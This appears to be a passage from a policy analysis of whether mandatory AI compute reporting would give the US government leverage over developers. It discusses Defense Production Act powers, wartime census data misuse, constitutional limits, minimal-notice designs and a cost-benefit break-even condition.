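Here the government's power came from its ability to refuse an export licence. The government could calculate its share from the value of the sales, without knowing what Nvidia's customers had trained or how many chips Nvidia used itself. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare think the payments may be unconstitutional, according to SAN. The payments still faced a legal challenge in June. Even if a court eventually found them unconstitutional, Nvidia had good reason to accept the terms, because it couldn't make the sales without a licence.

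Developers now face the same kind of pressure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, showing that it could restrict models as well as chips. An official could offer to lift such controls in return for a fee or a change in the model's safeguards. The government would need to know that the model existed and was valuable, which is obvious once customers are using it.

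The DPA came up more directly in November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, having admitted to an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, asked whether the act could help pressure the board to bring Huang back. A Pentagon official denied the report.

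The act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive. According to a person familiar with the reported discussions, the government could instead have made Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, which would have hurt its profits and probably its share price. President Trump publicly called for Huang's return and telephoned a board meeting to argue for it. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nobody has shown that the possible use of the DPA influenced the decision, and the president's open campaign may have been enough.

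Compute reports would have helped little. A cluster inventory would have listed the chips that Nvidia used itself, but the reported threat concerned the chips it made for other companies. Officials could use Nvidia's published sales to estimate the damage.

These three cases are good evidence that the US government can put heavy pressure on AI companies without compute reports. They are weaker evidence that the reports would be harmless, because no such reports were required at the time and the cases can't show what officials would have done with them.

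### What officials can already see

The leverage a government gains from a compute report depends on how much new information the report gives it. Governments already know a lot about the largest American developers.

| Existing source | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Revenue, spending on compute and major commitments | Chips at each site and dates of future training runs |
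| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Internal documents relevant to an investigation | Regular updates and matters outside the investigation |
| Power and building permits | Location, size and maximum power supply of a site | Who rents the chips and what they run |
| Satellite images | Construction progress, cooling equipment and generators | Type and number of chips inside |
| Independent estimates | Likely owners of most advanced chips | Exact location of most chips and their current use |

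Securities filings have become more useful as leading developers prepare to sell shares to the public. By June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In one such filing, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool, which would help an official looking for a company that could redirect chips to government work. But investors mainly need to know what the chips cost and earn, so a filing won't necessarily include the chips' addresses.

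Investigators can demand more. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas gave the government access to internal records without a compute-reporting law, though they weren't a general survey of computing power. The investigation itself may also give the government leverage, since a company facing possible penalties has reason to cooperate on other matters.

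Permits and lawsuits reveal where companies are building. SAN reports that xAI's data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, began with 18 temporary gas turbines and later had nearly 60. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, alleging that the turbines were operating illegally. The Justice Department argued in June that they were too important to national security to stop. Officials therefore knew about the site and its power supply without an inventory from xAI. The case also suggests that the government has leverage over a company that relies on its support in court, because it could withdraw that support.

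Analysts can roughly estimate a site's chip count from its power supply. If a permit shows that a site can receive 150 megawatts, it can run roughly 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the cooling. An official report of 92,000 would be more accurate, but a government that wanted 20,000 of them would probably have approached the company with only the estimate.

The gap is larger for rented chips, small sites and less prominent companies. Epoch AI has matched most frontier AI chips to owners but few to buildings, so officials would learn much more from reports of where chips are than from reports of who owns them. Reporting would also add more leverage over a little-known developer with chips in several rented buildings than over Google.

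Regular reports would also add less in the United States than they might seem to, because the Defense Production Act already lets officials survey companies. Officials could order an inventory when they wanted one, as New York did with ventilators. A standing duty to report would mainly save them perhaps several weeks of writing questions, waiting for answers and dealing with companies that objected.

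### Which reports would add the most leverage?

A report gives officials more leverage if it reveals something they can still take, interrupt or block, and less if they could easily have learned the same thing elsewhere. On that basis, the five kinds of report rank as follows.

| Rank | Report | New information most useful for leverage | Added leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cluster inventory with locations and planned purchases | Which chips exist now, where they are and what is coming | High |
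| 2 | Notice of a planned run | When a company will need its chips most | Moderate to high |
| 3 | Allocation disclosure | Which uses could give up computing power | Moderate; high when combined with an inventory |
| 4 | Provider's report on its customers | Which supplier could cut a developer off | Low to moderate; higher for foreign or little-known customers |
| 5 | Total of a finished run | How much computing a model took | Low |

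The order of the middle three is debatable, because it depends on how much detail each report includes and what the government wants.

A cluster inventory comes first because it describes property the company still has. The DPA requires that a supplier be "capable" of filling a priority order. An inventory would help an official show this, and would make it harder for the company to claim it had no suitable chips. The DPA also prohibits hoarding materials that the president has designated as scarce. If a president designated AI chips as scarce, inventories would show which companies had unusually large stocks.

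Officials can send an ordinary priority order to the company's headquarters, so the location of its chips matters mostly when they expect the company to disobey or want to know whether the chips are within their legal reach. The US government can control a cluster in Texas much more easily than one in Abu Dhabi. If officials know about planned purchases, they can also redirect a shipment or delay a permit before the company has the chips.

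Notice of a planned training run mainly helps a government time its demands. Suppose a company reports that it will use 3.1 × 10^26 operations between May and July. If it runs chips like those in the earlier example at 40% utilisation, officials can infer that it will need about 100,000 of them throughout those months. They also know when taking chips would delay the run most. The same notice gives a safety regulator time to prepare tests, so it is hard to remove this leverage without losing much of the safety benefit.

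A report on how a company uses its computing power shows officials what it could most easily give up. If 7% is idle, the company could probably meet a small request without stopping a training run. If officials also know that the company has one million similar chips, they can calculate that 70,000 are idle, and the company can no longer plausibly claim a general shortage. Knowing the share used for research would also help officials judge how much a threat to interrupt that work might hurt the company.

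A cloud provider's report matters most when a developer has no data centres of its own. Officials who knew that one company supplied 80% of a developer's computing power could put pressure on that company instead of on the developer. For a well-known American laboratory, public announcements may already reveal the supplier. The provider reports in the 2023 executive order covered only foreign customers, so they would mainly have increased American leverage over foreign developers and their governments.

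The total compute for a finished run is the least useful figure to a government that wants to take something from a developer, because the company has already used that compute. The government could tax the total, much as it taxes last year's wages, but Congress would have to pass the tax first and could more easily base it on revenue or chip purchases. The total can also reveal an unreleased model that the government might want for itself.

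Officials can estimate how many chips a developer used for a training run if it reports the run's dates as well as its total compute, but not from the total alone. A run of 10^26 operations that took 29 days implies about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, while the same run over 90 days needs only about 32,000.

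## Which safeguards could limit what a government does with the reports?

A legislature can restrict what officials do with compute reports, or it can require less reporting. A legal restriction barely hinders a safety regulator, which still sees every figure, but it depends on the government obeying its own rules. Requiring less reporting prevents officials from misusing the omitted figures, but also deprives the regulator of them.

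### Confidentiality and limits on purpose

The Defense Production Act (DPA) bars officials from publishing survey answers that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president makes an exception for national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same fine or prison term as a company that refuses to answer. The penalty may deter individual officials from leaking, but it is a weak deterrent against misuse that the government's leaders have approved, because they also oversee the prosecutors.

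The rule protects a developer from competitors and journalists much better than from the rest of the government. Until 1992, the same section had a separate rule that expressly barred officials from disclosing the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, to most other federal agencies. The general rule doesn't mention other agencies, so a government lawyer could argue that it allows officials to share a developer's reports with them.

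The rule also doesn't restrict the agency that collects the answers. The act lets the president gather information for its "enforcement or the administration", and administering the act includes placing priority orders. An official could therefore use a company's chip inventory to draft an order for its chips without disclosing anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security assures companies on one of its survey pages that their individual answers won't affect their eligibility for government funding. That assurance covers only one kind of misuse, and a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

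The EU's AI Act comes closer to limiting what authorities can use the reports for. Under Article 78, they must keep business information confidential, request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers under the act, and delete the data once they no longer need it for those purposes. These limits hardly hinder the safety regulator. But authorities can still exchange information with one another, and companies must still provide information that national criminal law requires. The European Commission has no army and collects no corporate taxes, so the greater risk is probably that a member state's government obtains the reported figures.

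A legislature could go further and ban any use of compute reports except for safety, but the ban would be hard to apply because officials often have several motives at once. For example, the White House's request that Anthropic limit access to Mythos combined a safety concern with an interest in the government's own supply. Such a ban probably could not have separated the two.

### What a company could ask a court to do

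If a company defies a DPA subpoena, the government has to ask a federal judge to order compliance, so the company can object before it hands anything over. Later misuse of a report is harder to challenge, because an official who uses the dates of a training run to time a threat doesn't have to mention the report, and the company may never learn who read it.

A developer could also argue that its compute figures are trade secrets, and that a reporting duty takes its property without compensation. xAI made a similar argument against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge found that xAI's claim, as presented, was unlikely to succeed, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* explains that the judge accepted that training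 data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors'.

That was an early ruling, and a company with more specific evidence might do better. But California's law requires publication, and a government would probably find it easier to defend a requirement to report confidentially.

### Usage figures, encrypted data and opinions

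The US Constitution may limit what the government can ask for. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and the First protects freedom of speech, including the right not to speak. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines rules that make cloud companies report on their customers, and its conclusions depend on the kind of information the government demands.

| What the cloud company must report | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
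|---|---|---|
| Computing power used, time of a run, customer's name and payment details | Probably no protection, because the cloud company records these for its own business | Probably allowed, as undisputed facts that the company already collects |
| A customer's encrypted data or model | Probably protected | Making the company write decryption tools is probably compelled speech |
| An opinion on whether a model could help attackers | May require a search of protected data | Courts may apply a stricter test, because this is a judgement rather than a plain fact |

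The first row is based on a 1979 Supreme Court decision about telephone records. The court held that the Fourth Amendment protected a person's phone conversations but not the numbers they dialled, which the telephone company recorded for ordinary business reasons. Lu compares figures for computing use to the dialled numbers, and encrypted training data to the conversations.

To keep their data private, many cloud customers hold their own encryption keys. Some use confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a job so that even the cloud company can't look inside. Lu argues that these measures support a legal expectation of privacy, much as locking a briefcase does.

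The Fourth Amendment usually doesn't apply when a cloud company discovers something while enforcing its own rules and reports it. But if a statute makes the company search its customers' data mainly to help the government, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and apply the amendment to the search. A duty to report what a cloud company already knows is therefore legally safer than a duty to search customers' data.

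The step from encryption to privacy is the easiest to dispute. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or a foreign language, which he said the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Critics reply that encryption does shut people out, because a reader can learn a language but can't guess a modern encryption key. Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since extended protection to mobile phones' contents and location records, partly because they reveal so much.

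The court has not ruled on encryption itself. If Kerr is right, an agency that lawfully obtained an encrypted dataset could decode it without a further warrant. It might still need the cloud company's help, and the First Amendment argument against compelling that help is also untested. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

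Even if judges accepted Lu's whole argument, it would do little to prevent extraction. The Constitution might keep a developer's data and code from officials, but officials don't need either to requisition chips. They need the size of a cluster, the dates of a run and the name of the supplier, which Lu's analysis leaves largely unprotected. Lu recommends limiting reports to usage figures to protect privacy, and acknowledges that this would make them less useful to regulators. Such reports would still be quite useful to a government that wants computing power.

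### The census promise and the Second World War

In 1910 President Taft promised Americans that nobody could be "harmed in any way by furnishing the information required" for the census. Anderson and Seltzer (2009) report in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* that during the First World War, officials used individual census answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, on the ground that Taft's proclamation was not law. In 1929 Congress passed a statute that restricted both businesses' and individuals' answers to statistical uses.

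The statute protected individual answers for about a decade. In late 1939, the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies asked for access to them. The census director, William Lane Austin, objected, and the administration dropped the idea. In early 1941, it forced Austin to retire. In *Discussion*, a 2006 journal comment, Anderson and Seltzer report that Austin's successor, J. C. Capt, began working to change the law within days of his appointment. His first bill stalled in the House. In February 1942, two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, he had a similar provision added to the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March.

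The new provision let the commerce secretary give other agencies any record "now or hereafter in the possession" of the department for use in the war, regardless of other laws. This included answers that people and companies had already given under the 1929 promise.

War agencies quickly used it. Anderson and Seltzer found evidence of at least 31 requests for business information in the first 96 days after the president issued rules for such requests. In 1944 the Defense Plants Corporation, a wartime government agency, requested and received the output figures for individual chemical plants from the 1939 census of manufacturers. Companies seem to have accepted such disclosures as part of the war effort. The chemical plant case is a close parallel to compute reporting because figures that companies had filed in confidence later gave the government a guide to industrial capacity.

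In early 1942, the Census Bureau also helped the government find Japanese Americans by giving the War Department small-area counts of their population. The army then forced those on the West Coast out of their homes and into camps. Kenneth Prewitt, a later census director, told LAist that the figures showed which blocks to search, though they didn't identify any individual.

The Census Bureau also supplied names in at least one case. In August 1943, the treasury secretary requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Secret Service wanted them because of an alleged threat to President Roosevelt. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the bureau complied within seven days. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, the list also gave each person's age, sex, citizenship and occupation.

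Anderson and Seltzer found no record of the bureau handing over Japanese Americans' names from other parts of the country, and it is unclear whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list. Seltzer thinks the quick response points to a well-established practice. That is plausible, but the speed is only indirect evidence. The bureau had no records of the transfer and had long denied releasing individual data. Anderson and Seltzer found the correspondence more than 60 years later, in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. A company might also not learn for decades that its confidential report had reached another agency.

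The block counts also show that publishing only totals can still be risky. Anderson and Seltzer use the term "meso data" for totals covering an area small enough that officials can use them to target a group without knowing any names. Very few companies own large AI clusters, so a published total for one state could easily describe a single company, even if the table doesn't name it.

### What happened after the war

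The wartime provision lapsed in 1947, but other departments kept asking for confidential business data. In 1957 the Justice Department was investigating whether oil companies had fixed prices during the Suez crisis. It wanted reports the companies had voluntarily filed with the Bureau of Mines, which had promised to disclose them only to defence agencies. The Interior Department, which ran the bureau, refused in March but gave in that September after the attorney general asked again. A 1942 law already allowed confidential data to go to an agency that could compel companies to provide the same information, so the Justice Department did not need a new one.

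Officials in charge of statistical policy tried to stop the transfer and then to keep it quiet. One wrote to a superior, "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". In 1991 the Justice Department decided that the agency that ran the weekly oil-stock surveys also had to share individual companies' data with any federal agency that wanted it for official use. Those surveys are therefore a less reassuring example of restraint, even though the government never seized the oil.

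Legislators can strengthen protection as well as remove it. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand a paper company's own copies of its census forms, because the law protected only the government's copies. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year. In 2002 it barred all federal statistical agencies from using confidential data in identifiable form for anything except statistics. An AI safety regulator couldn't adopt that rule unchanged, because it has to act on individual reports, for example by asking to test a particular company's model.

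A later legislature can always lift a promise of confidentiality, so collecting less information gives more lasting protection. If the 1940 census had not asked about race, Census Director J. C. Capt could not have supplied a list of Japanese Americans. The government would have had to ask people openly about their race, when they had good reason to refuse to answer.

This protection is weaker for chips because officials could order a DPA survey within weeks, though the public might notice the demand. Compute figures also become outdated much faster than census answers do. A person's ancestry doesn't change, but a 2024 inventory would miss every chip a company has installed since.

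### Ways to report less

A developer could report a range instead of an exact total, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation in the earlier examples, a 90-day run in that range would need between 32,000 and 96,000 chips. The regulator loses little information, because the estimates may be off by 30% and are only a rough guide to what a model can do. A range gives less protection if officials can combine it with other information, such as the power supply of the developer's only large data centre.

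Reports could leave out the location of the chips. This would mainly protect small sites and rented chips, since the largest sites are already public knowledge. It wouldn't hinder tests, because testers need the model, which they can often use remotely. But it would make undeclared training runs harder to find, since inspectors wouldn't know where to look.

Delayed reporting is a workable safeguard for some reports but not for others. If companies reported their chip inventories six months late, officials who wanted to take chips would have an outdated list, but researchers could still follow the industry's growth. A notice of a planned training run that arrived six months late might come too late for testing the model before release.

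Deleting old reports protects companies from a future government, but the regulator may need those reports to adjust its threshold or to prove that a company lied. Deletion also fails if another agency has already made a copy. Ethelbert Stewart, who ran the federal labour statistics bureau in the 1920s, reportedly told a congressional committee that he would burn carmakers' records before handing them over. The companies would still have had their own copies, which officials could have demanded.

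A civilian agency could hold the reports and keep them from the officials who place defence orders. An independent auditor could keep the detailed figures and tell the government only whether a company had followed the rules. This would slow the regulator down and make it depend on the auditor's competence. Both arrangements are still open to pressure. The administration replaced Austin when it wanted a more cooperative census director, and a court can order an auditor to produce its files.

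Technical checks could also limit what a government learns. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that monitoring software on chips should collect only a few pieces of information, such as a snapshot of the model's weights or whether a training run has passed a threshold. The snapshot would reveal far more.

Cryptography could let a company prove a total without revealing the work behind it. In the design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the process has four steps:

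1. Devices on the network cables record what the company's chips are doing.
2. The government receives a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. It can't reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The government later picks some hashes at random, and the company feeds the matching records into a sealed computer.
4. The computer checks the records and releases only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations.

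A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could eventually replace the sealed computer. The draft treats such proofs as a backup until the technology matures.

The draft, which is about agreements between rival countries, argues that total training compute is too coarse a measure to enforce strict ones. It therefore proposes recording every use of a model, so that governments can check compliance with new rules without installing new hardware. This flexibility would also help a government that wanted to misuse the system. The company would have to store the full records for as long as the government might ask about them, and a later law could require the sealed computer to answer different questions. A domestic regulator that only needs to know whether a training run is above a threshold could record much less.

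### A minimal notice

Suppose a law's only aim is to let a regulator test a model before the developer releases it or uses it widely inside the company. The developer in the previous section's example, which plans a run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations from May to July, could then file a very short notice.

| Information | Include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company and contact person | Yes | The regulator has to arrange access |
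| Whether the run exceeds 10^26 operations | Yes | This triggers the tests |
| Type of model, such as general-purpose or biological | Yes | The regulator has to choose suitable testers |
| Week in which a version will be ready to test | Yes | The regulator has to book them |
| Earliest date of release or wide internal use | Yes | The tests have to finish before then |
| Exact compute and start date | No | Officials could use them to estimate the number of chips |
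| Number, location and supplier of the chips | No | Testers don't need to know |
| Shares of computing power by use | No | They don't affect the date of the tests |

If the regulator needs 60 days to prepare, the company would file in early June for tests in the first week of August. An official who read the notice could guess that training was under way, but couldn't work out how many chips it was using without the exact compute total and the start date.

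The company would keep its detailed calculation, and an outside auditor would confirm that its answer about the threshold was correct. The law would protect the company's copy from other agencies, except in a prosecution for filing a false notice. Congress gave similar protection to copies of census forms in 1962. After the tests, the regulator would delete the dates and keep the results.

One safeguard would require the regulator to tell a company whenever another agency asked for its report. An internal log of requests would probably not be enough. In 1942, agencies that requested statistical data from the Census Bureau were supposed to send a copy of each request to the government's statistical policy office. Within about three months, the office's director had to remind three agencies of the rule. A company would have a much stronger reason than such an office to object to a request.

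This design has drawbacks for safety. The regulator couldn't check before training begins how well a company protects its model's weights, so it would need a standing security rule for all large developers. It also couldn't use the notices to find undeclared runs, and would have to rely on whistleblowers and cloud companies' records. The law would also need a minimum period for tests, perhaps 30 days, so that a company couldn't offer its model for testing the day before release.

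Officials would still learn roughly when an interruption would hurt the developer most. The notice could give only the month when the model will be ready, but then the testers might wait weeks with nothing to test.

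## When would the safety benefit outweigh the added leverage?

Even a minimal notice of a training run gives officials some leverage over the developer, so someone has to judge whether the warning it provides is worth that. Companies, campaigners and researchers argued about this in 2024, when the US Commerce Department asked for comments on its proposal to require reporting under the Defense Production Act. The argument became less theoretical in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the same law against Anthropic. People disagree about how much a report would help a regulator and how bad it would be for a government to control an AI company.

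### Reporting as a first step

*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes the proposal as a dry procedural measure that would have companies email an agency once or twice every few months. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought it mattered because officials would learn which information is useful and how to interpret it. Most stricter schemes would need officials with that experience.

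The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, supported the rule because it thought the government might need the information to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development". It also noted that a company could start a risky run just after filing its quarterly report, so it wanted companies to report unplanned large runs within about a week.

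Lifland applies the first-step argument to limits on AI research. Suppose a law requires a company to monitor its most capable models whenever they run internally. An auditor can confirm this on the chips the company has declared, but the company could run unmonitored copies on undeclared chips. Lifland concludes that nearly every limit short of switching the chips off requires verified disclosure of how a company uses its compute. He also thinks that delaying only training runs would let better algorithms accumulate unused, so progress could jump when the delay ended. He reports medium confidence in these arguments.

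But a first step is worth little unless someone takes the next one, and supporters often want the next one to be large. MIRI asked for the types and numbers of chips in each cluster, expansion plans, electricity contracts and details of large customers, including some below the threshold. It also wanted to know how operators would shut down a cluster and who could order a shutdown. The Future of Life Institute's comment, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed a registry of large collections of chips.

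A regulator could use shutdown plans in an emergency, but an official could also use them to threaten a company. MIRI proposed several levels of confidentiality but insisted that the information's sensitivity should not excuse weak oversight. The confidentiality levels would mainly guard against leaks.

### Reporting as the start of wider control

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked the department to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act (DPA) is meant for emergencies, that AI is not one, and that the reporting would continue indefinitely. Two of its staff, Schmidt and Kimbrell, had already told a House subcommittee in *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (2024) that the act was "ripe for abuse" because it lacked checks and balances. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thought Biden's order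 set a bad precedent for regulating AI through the DPA.

Bullock thinks the legal objection is weak. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used it for other civilian purposes, such as keeping natural gas flowing to California. But he accepts that critics can reasonably call the rule bad policy. As he notes, President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that using the survey power in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners.

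*US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, predicted that the reports would cost established companies little but could become the basis for export controls. The government imposed controls in June 2026 without the reports. According to Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, it acted because Amazon had told it about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also supplies it with computing power, so the warning came from a compute provider that no reporting law covered.

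The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 is better evidence for the critics. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes the lawyer Joel Dodge as saying that no government had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. LawAI called the threat an enormous escalation, because Biden had used only the act's information-gathering power and Hegseth was probably threatening to use its power to compel. But LawAI added that Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't apply to AI at all.

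A reporting duty can therefore add leverage as a legal precedent, even after the reports stop. The best remedy is to give the duty its own statute. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which Bullock would also have preferred. A separate statute wouldn't repeal the DPA, but it would be harder for a government lawyer to cite as proof that the DPA covers AI.

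### Voluntary commitments

The Trump administration prefers to rely on companies' promises. According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, the president has rejected new regulations and prioritized the country's lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies that signed the September 2026 accord also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways.

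The best argument for relying on voluntary cooperation is that engineers can explain a new danger sooner and better when they talk to the government willingly than when they fill in a quarterly form. If a company would tell the government anyway, requiring it to report gives the state more leverage and adds paperwork without improving safety.

Bullock replies that under a voluntary commitment, companies choose what to share and when. The company with the most to hide is the least likely to volunteer it. A voluntary system also doesn't necessarily give the government less leverage than a mandatory one. A statute can limit what officials may ask for, and a company can go to court if they ask for more. When OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it had no such limit to cite.

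The leading developers did not reject mandatory reporting in 2024. Bullock reports that Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every three, more time to answer, and secure handling of the information. OpenAI went further, asking that the government use the information only to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This restriction is weaker than it looks because an official could argue that a priority order for the army also keeps AI available.

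### Leverage as a benefit

Some people want the government to have more power over AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues for using the DPA to nationalise them without compensation. He points out that a few executives control a technology that some of their own staff think could kill everyone, while the public can't see what happens inside the companies. On this view, a chip inventory is a better idea because it would help the state take over the companies.

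Public control also has some appeal within the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks). He added that this didn't seem very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

Whoever holds office gets the leverage, and that person may care little about safety. The US government became Intel's largest shareholder as part of an effort to reshape the defence industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). In its dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer restrictions on the company's model. Two Democratic senators objected to the possible use of the Defense Production Act, saying Congress had passed it to respond to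 emergencies and protect national security (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*).

If a legislature decided to nationalise the industry, it could order an inventory then. Standing reports would give every government before then the same information without requiring such a decision.

### The break-even condition

All of these positions can be compared with one condition. Compute reporting is worthwhile if

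p × H > (q × A) + C

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | How much the report reduces the chance of a serious harm from AI in a given year |
| H | The size of that harm |
| q | How much the report increases the chance that the government abuses its power over a company in that year |
| A | The size of that abuse, including harm to people outside the company |
| C | The yearly cost of preparing and handling the reports |

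The safety benefit and the added leverage are both changes from what would happen without the report. Preventing a harm doesn't count as a benefit of the report if a whistleblower would have warned the regulator in time. Similarly, a threat against the company doesn't count as a harm of the report if officials would have made it anyway, using the company's government contracts as leverage. A successful threat counts as abuse, but an ordinary tax or a justified safety order doesn't.

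With invented numbers, suppose that the report lowers the chance of harm by 0.2 percentage points and the harm has a size of 1,000. It raises the chance of abuse by 0.5 points, the abuse has a size of 300, and compliance costs 0.1:

- benefit: 0.2% × 1,000 = 2
- cost: (0.5% × 300) + 0.1 = 1.6
- result: a gain of 0.4

If q, the added chance of abuse, doubles to 1%, the cost rises to 3.1, for a net loss of 1.1. The break-even point is about 0.63%, so a fairly small error in q could reverse the answer.

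The chance of prevention is small because several things have to go right. Suppose that the yearly chance of the harm is 4%. In half of those cases, the model is above the compute threshold and the regulator would not have heard about it in time by other means. The regulator acts on the report in 40% of those, and its action works a quarter of the time. Then

p = 4% × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2%.

Much of the disagreement is about particular terms. Bessent trusts the laboratories to deal with the danger themselves, which implies a low p. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation expects a high q. Ackerman would count some of what others call abuse as a benefit. If he counted all of it that way, the same numbers would give a gain of 2 + 1.5 − 0.1 = 3.4.

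Under Lifland's argument, the benefit of reporting includes the value of later rules it leads to. Suppose there is a 20% chance that reporting leads to a rule that reduces the chance of harm by another percentage point. That adds 0.2 × 1% × 1,000 = 2 to the benefit. If the rule would also raise the chance of abuse by 2 percentage points, supporters who count that benefit must also count the added expected harm from abuse, which is 0.2 × 2% × 300 = 1.2.

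### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

The compliance burden is the only part of this tradeoff with a direct estimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cites the government's estimate of 5,000 hours a year in total for up to fifteen companies. The Chamber calculates a maximum of 333 hours per company, though the same total would mean 1,000 hours each if only five companies had to report. After surveying its members, the Chamber said the estimate was too low because legal, engineering and forecasting teams would all have to contribute. It recommended annual reports.

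At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1 million. This fits the example if one unit is $10 million, which makes the harm $10 billion and the abuse $3 billion. If the true burden were five times the government's estimate, the gain of 0.4 would disappear. That burden would still be only about one full-time employee at each of fifteen companies, but it matters because the expected harm and the expected abuse are nearly equal.

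| Input | Evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| p, harm prevented | Larger models tend to be more capable; AI agents have broken into real systems | How often a compute report would lead to an action that works |
| H, size of harm | Damage from past cyberattacks and epidemics | How much worse AI could make them |
| q, abuse added | Better information helps governments collect taxes; the US government has threatened AI companies without compute reports | How many more threats the reports would cause |
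| A, size of abuse | Some losses to the company, such as lost sales | Effects on rivals, investment and political freedom |
| C, compliance | The government's estimate and the Chamber's objection | The true number of hours |

The probability that compute reporting prevents a disaster (p) and the probability that it causes an abuse matter most and have the weakest evidence. Nobody has shown that a compute report prevented a disaster or caused an abuse, and governments have made little use of these reports. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) objected that a compute threshold could miss capable models that use less compute, which would lower p.

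People can also underestimate the harm of an abuse if they look only at its target. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute wrote that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do. If ten companies quietly weaken their safeguards after seeing another punished, the harm is much greater than the first company's lost contracts.

### Three kinds of government

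The condition gives different answers for different governments. These examples keep the invented sizes of 1,000 and 300 and change only the probabilities.

| Government | Expected harm prevented | Expected abuse added | Compliance cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can act on notice; strong courts | 0.2% × 1,000 = 2 | 0.25% × 300 = 0.75 | 0.1 | Gain of 1.15 |
| Regulator has no power to act | 0.04% × 1,000 = 0.4 | 0.5% × 300 = 1.5 | 0.1 | Loss of 1.2 |
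| Executive already uses threats; reports include chip inventories | 0.2% × 1,000 = 2 | 1% × 300 = 3 | 0.1 | Loss of 1.1 |
| The same executive; minimal notice only | 0.12% × 1,000 = 1.2 | 0.1% × 300 = 0.3 | 0.1 | Gain of 0.8 |

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a system in which a regulator can act and strong courts can check it. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court.

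Anthropic's draft bill would protect developers more because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would make a bad order less likely but could delay a halt when days matter. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule doesn't cover actions taken for other reasons, so the Pentagon could still place a priority order for defence.

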